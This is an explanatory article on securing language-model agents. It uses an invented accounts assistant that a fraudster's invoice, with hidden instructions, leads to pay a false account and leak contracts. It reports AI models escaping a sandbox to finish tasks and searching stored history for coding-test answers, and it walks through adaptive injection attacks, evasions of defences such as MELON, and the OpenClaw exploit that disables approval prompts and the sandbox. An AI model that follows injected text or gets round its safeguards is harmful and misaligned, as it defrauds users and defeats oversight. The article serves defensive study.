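# Security architecture for language-model agents: which risks model-level defences cannot address

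## What is a language-model agent, and where can it be defended?

A language model is a program that predicts what text will follow the text it is given. It becomes an agent when ordinary software runs it in a loop and lets it call tools that can read a mailbox, search files, run code, operate a web page or move money. Companies use agents to write software, answer correspondence and keep records. Giving an agent more access generally makes it more useful but also more dangerous, because it reads text from strangers and acts with its owner's permissions. A hostile email can therefore lead to a payment, a deleted file or a leaked contract. Engineers can defend against such attacks by changing the model or by changing the software and permissions around it, and the two approaches have very different limits.

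### The agent loop

When an agent takes an action, the model only outputs a structured request, called a tool call, and the surrounding software executes it. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their inputs, the model chooses which to call, and the developer's code runs the operation and returns the result.

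Take an accounts assistant at an imaginary company. It can read supplier email, search company files, send mail and start payments. A clerk asks it to pay the paper supplier's March invoice if the invoice matches the order. A normal run goes like this:

1. The software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model receives at one moment: the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, any notes stored from earlier sessions, and the clerk's request.
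2. The model outputs a tool call to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and appends the invoice email to the context.
3. The software sends the longer context back to the model, which now outputs a call to search the company files. The purchase order comes back and joins the context too.
4. The amounts agree, so the model outputs a payment call with a payee, an account number and a sum. The software submits it to the bank and appends the confirmation.
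5. The model outputs an ordinary message to the clerk instead of another tool call, and the loop ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the context moves through the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each item in the initial context has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight it should have. Before the model runs, though, everything becomes a single sequence of tokens, the integers that stand for pieces of text. Each round repeats the earlier context and adds to the end of it, possibly for hundreds of tool calls. So the email the assistant opened in step 2 is still in the model's input when the model fills in the account number in step 4.

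Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, compress the model's part of the loop into one line:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

At step t, the agent samples an action aₜ from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the trajectory Trₜ₋₁ (every earlier action with its result) and the stored memory Mₜ. The same context can therefore produce different actions on different runs. The supplier's email is part of the trajectory, so it is an input to f just as the clerk's request is.

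### How a stranger's email becomes an instruction

Now suppose a fraudster wrote the email. It looks like the usual invoice, but below the total the fraudster has hidden a note for automated processing, in white text on a white page. According to the note, the supplier has changed banks and payment must go to a new account. The fraudster also instructs the processor to send the current supplier contracts to an outside address for verification, and to leave both the bank change and the contract request out of its summary.

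The clerk makes the same innocent request. The software fetches the email and appends its full text, including the white letters. If the attack works, the model outputs calls to search the files, send a message with the contracts attached, and pay the fraudster's account. Each call is well formed and uses a permission that the company gave the assistant. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that the log of such a theft contains only a successful, authorised request.

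This is prompt injection, text that makes a model do what an attacker wants. It is indirect when the text is in content the agent reads, as here, and direct when it arrives through the user. Siu and colleagues define indirect injection by context, not wording. It occurs when the agent follows instructions from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An order to pay a new account may be legitimate when the finance director types it and fraudulent when the same words appear in a stranger's invoice. A filter that examines only the words will therefore block some legitimate requests or let some attacks through.

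*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, uses the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The accounts assistant has all three. Removing any one of them would have kept the contracts safe, but an accounts assistant that cannot read supplier email would be of little use. The payment is a separate problem, because the fraudster can receive it without learning any secret from the company, and needs only an untrusted email and a payment tool in the same loop.

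### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have fought a similar-looking attack for nearly thirty years. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a web page lets staff look up a supplier, and pastes whatever they type between the quotation marks of a command such as `SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '...'`. An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after `x` closes the name early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, it returns every supplier.

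Parameterised queries fixed this. The program sends the command with an empty slot for the name and sends the typed text separately as the slot's value, so the database treats a quotation mark in that text as an ordinary character. This works because SQL's formal grammar determines what is a command and what is a value.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks misleads security professionals. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them, and has no parser to separate commands from values. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that designers should treat the model as an "inherently confusable" deputy, one that outsiders can always trick into misusing its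 authority.

In *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the AI search company Perplexity's response to a US government inquiry, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the underlying problem to the stored-program computer, which predates SQL and keeps instructions and data in the same memory. Each later platform brought its own version of the problem, and engineers responded with new barriers. Web applications separate user input from code, and phones confine each app to a sandbox. In agents, plain text acts as code, and much of that text does not exist until the agent is running.

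Developers try to build a separator between instructions and data into the model by marking outside text as data, assigning roles and training the model to give some roles priority over others. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, class these measures as best-effort heuristics, since the model has only learned to respect the markers and researchers have repeatedly found inputs that get past them. They also doubt that a strict separation would be desirable. An agent has to learn how to use a tool from its documentation, and the accounts assistant has to follow an invoice's instruction to quote reference 4471 with the payment.

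A model that obeyed the markers perfectly could still be misled by false data. If the fraudulent invoice contains no instruction, only the line "Account number:" followed by the fraudster's account, a model that ignores every command in the email but takes the payee's details from it will still pay the wrong person. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that data necessarily influences whatever a model does with it. They expect a working separation of instructions from data to eliminate a large share of prompt injections, but not to solve the problem. The company would still have to control where account numbers may come from.

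### Kinds of harm and their causes

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Engineers now usually name the properties these violations compromise: confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The accounts assistant breaches confidentiality when it mails the contracts to the fraudster. It breaches integrity when it pays the wrong account, because Li and colleagues use the term to cover unintended actions in the world, such as emails and financial transfers, as well as altered files. They also include less obvious harms, such as buying from one vendor when another offers the same quality for less, or giving the user a misleading summary that the user later relies on. Availability fails when the assistant gets stuck resubmitting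 a search and nobody can pay the suppliers on the due date. An attacker can cause this kind of failure by flooding the assistant with work, since language models are expensive to run and the extra load can exhaust the resources behind them.

Anthropic divides harms by their source into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. A clerk who tells the assistant to split a large invoice into two payments, so that each stays under the approval threshold, is misusing it. So is a clerk who tells it to delete a folder without checking what the folder holds.

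Model misbehaviour means a harmful action that nobody requested. For example, an assistant might resubmit a payment that timed out, so that the supplier is paid twice. Anthropic reports that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its own Claude models have escaped a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to limit what a program can reach, to finish a task, and have searched a project's stored history for the answers to a coding test.

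Outside attackers include people who write hostile emails and web pages. Li and colleagues also list suppliers of tools and models, eavesdroppers on the network, and people with access to the user's device. Some of these attackers can attack the agent's software by conventional means, without needing to influence the model.

In practice, these categories overlap. In February 2026, as an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee an ordinary-looking request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This was a direct prompt injection, but the user who delivered it meant no harm, and the instructions appeared to be the user's own. The result therefore exposes a gap in defences that rely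 on judging what the user intends, although a test of one well-made prompt does not show how often such attacks succeed in general. Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model would work in such a case, namely a block on the outgoing transfer and a file boundary that keeps the agent from reading the credentials.

### What the agent tends to do and what it is able to do

Model-level defences influence or screen what the model reads and writes. They include safety training, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), and classifiers that scan text for signs of an attack. A classifier counts as a model-level defence even if it is a separate program, because it too can misjudge text. System-level defences are rules that software outside the model enforces regardless of the model's output. According to Anthropic, measures in the model shape what an agent tends to do, while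 limits on its environment determine what it can do.

A company could write "never pay more than £5,000 without approval" into the assistant's system prompt, or it could configure the payment service to reject any larger sum that lacks an approval. The system prompt is only part of the model's context, so the model may follow instructions in a supplier's email instead. The payment service applies its limit even if the model has been completely deceived. Codex uses both approaches. According to Bolin, its context includes a message describing the sandbox, which is itself separate software. The sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies, so tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, regardless of what the message leads the model to expect.

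System-level rules are coarse, however. A £5,000 limit won't stop a fraudulent invoice for £4,900, but a model might if it notices something odd about the invoice. Training and screening can keep the success rate of attacks low, but an attacker who can send invoices all year needs only one to work. It therefore makes sense to use the model to reduce the number of failures and system-level rules to limit the loss from each one.

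Two old principles of computer security can guide how to set that cap. The first is least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as having every program and user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". When the clerk asks only for a summary of this week's supplier email, the assistant needs the mailbox but not the payment tool. If the software withholds that tool during the task, nothing in an email can start a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents typically get the same access to every tool whatever the task. This is partly because users describe tasks in ordinary language, and a person or program must work out which permissions each task needs.

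The other principle is the reference monitor, a component that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter the check can switch it off.
- Programs must always go through it, since any program that bypasses it becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny.
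- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson's panel used these requirements to reject the GCOS III operating system, partly because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. A language model is even harder to verify, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers and nobody can prove that it will always enforce a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues add that if a monitor refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can still look for the 1% it allows.

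For the accounts assistant, a reference monitor could be a short program between the agent and the bank that checks each payment against a register of verified supplier accounts. The assistant must not be able to edit the register or reach the bank any other way, such as through a browser that is already logged in. This program would have stopped the fraudster's payment regardless of what the model output. It would not have stopped the contracts from being sent out by email. A rule for email is harder to write because the assistant's job includes sending documents to people outside the company.

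## How far can training and filtering stop hostile instructions?

A rule for outgoing email is hard to write, so it would help a lot if the model ignored the fraudster's order to send the contracts. Developers have worked on this since prompt injection became known around 2022. The best current models ignore nearly all the injections in standard tests, but they do much worse against attackers who can study them and keep trying.

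### How the defences work

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, using conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to write a poem instead, and the training rewards the model for writing the summary. After many such examples, a command in a tool result usually influences the model less than the same command from the user. However, the model may still follow text that convincingly imitates a higher-ranking source.

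StruQ and SecAlign are training methods aimed specifically at injections. StruQ puts the user's request and the outside data into separate slots marked with reserved tokens, which software strips from the data so that an attacker can't copy them. It then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Some examples have a command planted in the data slot and a target answer that ignores it and carries out the user's request. SecAlign instead uses pairs of answers, one that obeys the user and one that obeys the planted command, and trains the model to make the first more likely and the second less likely.

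Marking the text takes less work because it needs no training. Spotlighting separates trusted from untrusted text with special delimiters and tells the model how to treat each kind. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last before answering.

Finally, a developer can add classifiers, usually smaller models that score text as safe or unsafe. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on tool results in many of its products, to flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. Its "auto mode" adds a classifier that blocks tool calls that look dangerous. The quality of these filters matters a lot. When Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an attacker that combined many known techniques, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no filters, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. Filters can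 also help when there is no attacker. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of "overeager" actions in Claude Code before they happen.

### What happened when attackers adapted

Until late 2025, researchers mostly tested these defences on fixed collections of known attacks, and many reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence and revises after each failure. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, which showed that the earlier figures were poor evidence of security.

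All the attacks followed the same loop: propose a text, run it against the defended model, score the result, and use the score to find a better text. The team ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks use access to the model's internals to calculate which wording changes push it towards the attacker's goal. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks and is trained to favour whatever worked. Search attacks keep a pool of candidate texts and have a language model produce variations on them. The fourth method was an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

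| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Marking or repeating text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Optimised system prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Test with a secret word | Every case tested |
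| MELON | Comparison with a second run | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules, while the other defences target injections. The results differ most from those of fixed tests for Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Its developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted injections, but Nasr and colleagues achieved 96% in the same setting.

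Many of the successful injections don't look like attacks. One that got past prompt sandwiching described the attacker's actions as a validation procedure that had to come before the user's request. Repeating the request afterwards didn't help, because the model treated those actions as a step towards fulfilling it. Another, which got past the Protect AI classifier, cited a company policy under which staff log each calendar change by deleting a tracking file. A filter strict enough to catch that would also catch a lot of real office mail, and the classifiers already raised more false alarms than the other defences. To get past StruQ, the attacking model imitated a system message in ordinary words, which requires none of the reserved tokens.

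MELON, a more sophisticated defence than most, runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the data, and MELON raises an alarm. An attacker who knew this evaded the check by adding a line telling the model to ignore the hostile instructions if it was only summarising a file.

On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively broke every case. Relying on automated testing is therefore risky, because a defence can withstand the best automated attack and still fail against a patient person.

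However, the test conditions favoured the attacker. The search attack on the classifiers received their confidence scores after each try, which a real classifier need not reveal, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They also warn that the percentages aren't comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure. The paper therefore refutes the claims of near-zero attack success, but it doesn't measure how much effort an attack on a particular company would take. Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers, which are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks, as one layer of a broader defence.

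The results suggest that training could work better if it used fresh attacks, generated against the model throughout. Image classifiers had the same problem a decade ago, when training on a fixed set of manipulated pictures failed against new manipulations. Training them on fresh attacks made them meaningfully more robust, though only to the kinds of attack used.

### What current models achieve

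Much of the recent evidence comes from tests by the security company Gray Swan and from the system cards, or reports, that Anthropic publishes with new models. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. Claude models had been near the top of this benchmark for several releases, so Anthropic replaced it with a harder one, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark.

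The July 2026 card for Opus 5 describes a new benchmark of 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan collected the attacks from people competing to break frontier models and chose ones that worked on several models. They aim at serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. According to Anthropic, a single attempt succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%, so one attempt on Sol was more likely to work than fifteen on Opus 5. The other GPT-5.6 versions, Terra and Luna, reached 30.4% and 43.9% within fifteen attempts. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this difference in set-up doesn't explain Claude's lead.

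By September, Gray Swan had enlarged the benchmark to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) superseded in November, reports an attack success rate of 0.1% on one attempt and 1.0% within fifteen. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within fifteen, and most others were between 24% and 53%. The rate for Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% because the set of attacks and some of the test conditions had changed, not because the model had become worse.

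Attack success rates also vary with the kind of work. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when the agent operated a graphical interface, where 4.1% of attackers succeeded within fifteen attempts. The figure was 0.3% in coding, and no attacker succeeded when the agent used ordinary tools. VentureBeat pointed out the same pattern in the older Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts against that model failed in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded in a graphical one.

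A harder test suggests that coding is less safe than these figures imply. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. A stronger version of Shade, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same scenarios. Anthropic's probes reduced that to 18.21%, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario.

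| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IPI benchmark, July | 15 | Attacker succeeds at least once: 2.0% |
| IPI benchmark, September | 15 | Attacker succeeds at least once: 4.8% |
| Browser use, July, no safeguards | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts |
| Browser use, July, auto mode | 10 per scenario | No successful attempts |
| Coding, first Shade, September | 200 per scenario | 2.68% of attempts |
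| Coding, stronger Shade, September | 200 per scenario | 90.93% of attempts |

These numbers shouldn't be averaged or read as a trend from row to row, because some give the chance of at least one success in a series of attempts, others give the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the scenarios and attackers differ. The ranking of models also changes between tests. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the July IPI benchmark (5.9% against 2.0% attack success within fifteen attempts) but far better against the stronger Shade, where 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 succeeded.

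Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a stress test rather than a forecast because it trains on the scenarios it attacks. That caveat is fair, but it also applies to the weaker Shade. Comparing the two shows that the earlier low rate was partly due to the attacker's limited training.

Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 against the stronger Shade, at 56.87%, and all the successful attacks came through an older model, Opus 4.8. A separate classifier, meant to stop people from using Fable 5.1 for hacking, had diverted about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a breach. That result may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the diverted requests may well have contained the more dangerous attacks. Still, the filter against hacking had sent requests to a model that was more vulnerable to hostile instructions. Anthropic says it is working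 on how its classifiers interact.

The most encouraging result comes from browser tests in July, when no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode on in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be up to about 2.3% of scenarios (at 95% confidence). But attackers don't sample at random. In the September round, which again ended at zero for Opus 5, Anthropic had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then replayed them against the newer models. Many still worked on the bare models, so they were real attacks, but nobody had revised them to get past auto mode. The twelve defences in 2025 failed against attacks that had been revised to get past them.

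### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, like throws of a die. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The observed rates were 33.6% and 63.0%.

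The prediction fails because p varies between combinations of task and attack, and 4.7% is only the average. Retrying helps quickly where p is relatively high and achieves little where it is near zero. As a simple model, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 7.5% for 63% of the combinations and never succeeds for the other 37%. The average success rate for one attempt is then 4.7%, and after 100 attempts at least one has succeeded for nearly all of the vulnerable 63%. For ten attempts the model predicts 0.63 × (1 − 0.925¹⁰), or about 34%, very close to the observed 33.6%. Only the ten-attempt result tests the model, because its parameters were chosen to match the rates for one and 100 attempts. A more gradual mix of probabilities might fit as well, and the 37% could include combinations where an attack would succeed on the thousandth attempt.

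The attack success rate against Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface flattens in the same way. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance of success on each would give a 99% chance of at least one success by the 24th. VentureBeat reports that the actual rate was 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. So the formula overstates the risk from simple repetition when p is an average. It can also understate the risk from an attacker who learns from failed attempts, because the fiftieth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

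Suppose an assistant reads 3,000 messages a day, five of them hostile. The success rate applies only to the hostile messages, which total 1,825 a year. At 0.1% each, the company should expect about 1.8 successful attacks a year, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the hostile messages are unrelated, the chance of at least one success in the year is about 84%. If they are copies of one text, there will probably be no successful attacks that year, but a text that does work may work repeatedly. Anthropic's ready-made prompt, for example, stole credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

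Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Agents running the same model may handle many of those inboxes, even at different companies, so they would share its weaknesses.

### Two theoretical limits

Better training keeps lowering the rates at which hostile instructions succeed, which raises the question of whether they could reach zero. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The first reader to comment questioned whether this general limit is known and suggested that a different kind of model might escape the problem. Two mathematical papers from 2026 help to settle what is known, although each proves less than its headline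 suggests.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model converts every token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by the same rule wherever the token came from. "Send" gets the same embedding in the clerk's request as in the fraudster's invoice. In three common systems for splitting text into tokens, between 61.5% and 82.3% of the tokens in system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages.

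Their security property concerns what they call control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or call a tool. Let s be the trusted instructions and u the untrusted text. If u and u′ mean the same thing and differ only in encoding, for instance because one has meaningless characters at the end, then the property requires that

control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

The argument that no such model can guarantee this has three steps. The first concerns telling trusted from untrusted text by its internal representation. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate for this task is

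½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With TV = 0.9, for example, even a perfect detector would misjudge 5% of cases. For single tokens the overlap follows from the shared vocabulary. For the richer representations deeper in the model, which reflect the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume it. They support the assumption with measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the two kinds of text moved apart in the early layers and partly together again later.

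Second, untrusted text feeds into the computation behind the control decisions, because the model can't use the text otherwise. Third, a meaning can have unlimited encodings, and training covers only finitely many. Good behaviour on those examples doesn't logically guarantee good behaviour on the rest.

The last step is sound, but it shows only that finite training can't certify the property. Pant and colleagues also conclude that the property must fail somewhere, which doesn't follow, because a model that refuses everything always satisfies it. A model that obeys every injected command in every encoding also satisfies it, so the property isn't enough for security. The theorem is best read as a reason to distrust any guarantee that rests on training examples alone, and it can't be used to estimate how often an attack will work.

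Pant and colleagues also exclude from the theorem models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, or that structurally block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions. They mention ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer on, as an early example of separation. An attacker can't forge this marking, but the model still has to learn not to follow instructions that appear in data. The theorem also doesn't cover software that allows or blocks tool calls independently of the model, such as the check that enforces the £5,000 payment limit.

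The second result, from Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, concerns filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. They assume that every prompt x has a danger score f(x), and that it is safe if the score is below some threshold τ. A filter D turns the prompt x into D(x). Ideally it would have three properties:

- Continuity, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
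- Preservation of utility, meaning that D(x) = x for every safe prompt.
- Completeness, meaning that f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt, so that whatever comes out is safe.

According to the theorem, no filter has all three properties if the score is continuous, safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning it doesn't split into separate pieces.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's danger score is its own value, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter must leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged. If it is continuous, it can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the filter isn't complete.

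Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt exactly at the threshold may be harmless, so they also prove a stronger theorem. If the danger score rises steeply enough beyond the threshold, a filter that can only change prompts gradually leaves a whole region of unsafe prompts unsafe. They tested this on 82 cells of a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo's behaviour. With a smooth filter, they used the theorem to predict that three cells would stay unsafe. All three did, as did 65 others for which the theorem gave no prediction.

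Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs with the proof assistant Lean, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but many real filters don't meet those assumptions. A classifier that blocks an email outright is discontinuous, because two nearly identical emails can fall on either side of its cut-off. On the number line, a filter that sends every point from 0.5 upwards to 0 is both complete and useful. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, a filter that was allowed to make jumps cleared every unsafe cell once the jumps were large enough. A separate theorem for finite sets of prompts shows that a complete filter must turn at least two different prompts into the same one, which loses little if one of them was an attack.

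The trilemma also doesn't apply to training, new architectures, output filters or human review. Blocking filters are exempt in theory, but they can still fail in practice because they have to identify which emails are dangerous. Nasr and colleagues fooled four such classifiers with attacks that didn't rely on topology.

### How low is low enough?

Neither theorem rules out a success rate too low to worry about, and there is a good case that some uses have already reached one. As Anthropic notes, real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and each failed attempt risks detection. Most of them send crude, untargeted messages, which current models and classifiers handle well. Success rates have also fallen quickly. On the same IPI test, the chance of a success within fifteen attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Companies accept comparable risks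 from their staff, who also fall for fraudulent emails. If an agent only summarises public web pages, with no access to secrets and no power to act, the worst it can do is produce a bad summary. At a success rate of 0.1%, expensive controls on such an agent make little sense.

The opposing argument is that a low average success rate is a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who has chosen a particular company as a target. Such an attacker can often open an account with the same model provider, build a rough copy of the company's agent and practise on it unseen. They can then send an injection that worked on the copy rather than a random sample of known ones, and it will probably keep working until the developer changes the model or its filters. The stronger Shade gives an idea of what preparation can achieve, even if few attackers could match its access to the test scenarios. The Decoder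 reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Falling success rates also offer little protection against a supplier's email that contains a plausible lie but no instruction.

Each argument is right for some agents, depending on how much harm a single successful attack does and whether the attacker can repeat it. For the accounts assistant, 1.8 successes a year at £4,900 each, just under the payment limit, would come to about £9,000. A company might accept that loss, but the estimate assumes that a fraudster who finds an invoice that works doesn't send it again. The contracts have no comparable limit, because one successful email can carry all of them.

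## Which weaknesses of agents are ordinary software flaws, and who has to fix them?

The accounts assistant depends on ordinary software, including a login page, a store of access tokens, and the code that reads files and carries out tool calls. If the login page leaks a token, a fraudster can log in as the clerk and download the contracts, however well the model resists hostile instructions.

### How often is the model involved?

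Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to separate flaws that depend on a language model from those that merely occur in the software around one. They took 230 open-source components from Huntr, a platform that pays people for finding flaws in AI software, and found 2,888 distinct flaws listed for them in three public vulnerability databases. Five security researchers labelled each flaw independently, traced how an attack would exploit it, and discussed their disagreements.

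They judged that 2,772 of the flaws had nothing to do with language models. Another 75 were in software that supports language models, but an attacker could exploit them without any output from the model. For example, a flaw in Transformers, a widely used library, lets a malicious model file run the attacker's code when the file is opened, before the model produces any output. Only 41 flaws, or 1.4% of the total, required the model to do something, such as write a harmful database query or choose a tool.

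The 41 flaws that needed the model make up 35% of the 116 related to language models, a more useful figure than 1.4% because most of the 2,888 flaws are irrelevant to agents. Ma and colleagues left doubtful cases out of the 41, and a count of database entries doesn't show how often criminals exploit each flaw. The flaws that needed the model were also more serious, with 21 of the 41 given the highest severity rating, a larger share than in any comparison group.

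Even when the model is involved, the mistake is often in ordinary code. In 20 of the 41 cases, the software ran code or expressions that the model had written. Langroid, a toolkit for building agents, evaluated model-written expressions as code, so an attacker who could influence an expression might take over the machine. Better training would make the model write fewer malicious expressions, but Langroid's developers could remove the danger by not running unchecked expressions.

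Ma and colleagues also tested whether AI can repair such flaws. They combined five repair tools with four models, and counted a repair as successful only if it blocked several variants of the attack and kept the program's normal functions working. On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the 41 flaws that needed the model and 36.6% of the 75 that didn't. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41. Newer models would probably do better.

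One of the failed repairs shows why these flaws are hard to fix. LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to data, ran database queries written by the model, and a query with the command ATTACH could create files that nobody had asked for. A repair tool blocked dangerous keywords, but this also blocked harmless queries containing the word "attach". LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to refuse the action, however the query was worded.

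Researchers have paid more attention to attacks that persuade the model than to flaws like these. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About 66% dealt with prompt injection and other attacks on what the model reads, while only four (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes.

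### Two attacks that bypass the model

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can read its owner's messages and control the owner's computer. In early 2026 it had a flaw, catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, that let a malicious web page take over both. (A CVE number identifies a known flaw in a public catalogue.) depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), an account by a security company that found the flaw, sets out the attack:

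1. The victim visits the attacker's page. A script on the page opens OpenClaw's control page through a link that names the attacker's server as the "gateway", the program that the control page takes its orders to.
2. The control page saves the address, connects to it immediately and sends along the victim's login token.
3. The script uses the token to connect to the victim's real gateway. That gateway may accept connections only from the victim's own computer, but the victim's browser is on that computer, and the gateway doesn't check which website opened the connection.
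4. The token carries administrator rights. The script uses them to switch off the prompts that ask for approval of dangerous commands, and to make OpenClaw run commands outside its sandbox.
5. The script sends a command, and the computer runs it.

This takes milliseconds, and no step depends on the model's output. The attacker can turn the sandbox off through OpenClaw's own interface, without having to find a hole in the sandbox. This violates Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor, that an attacker can't tamper with it.

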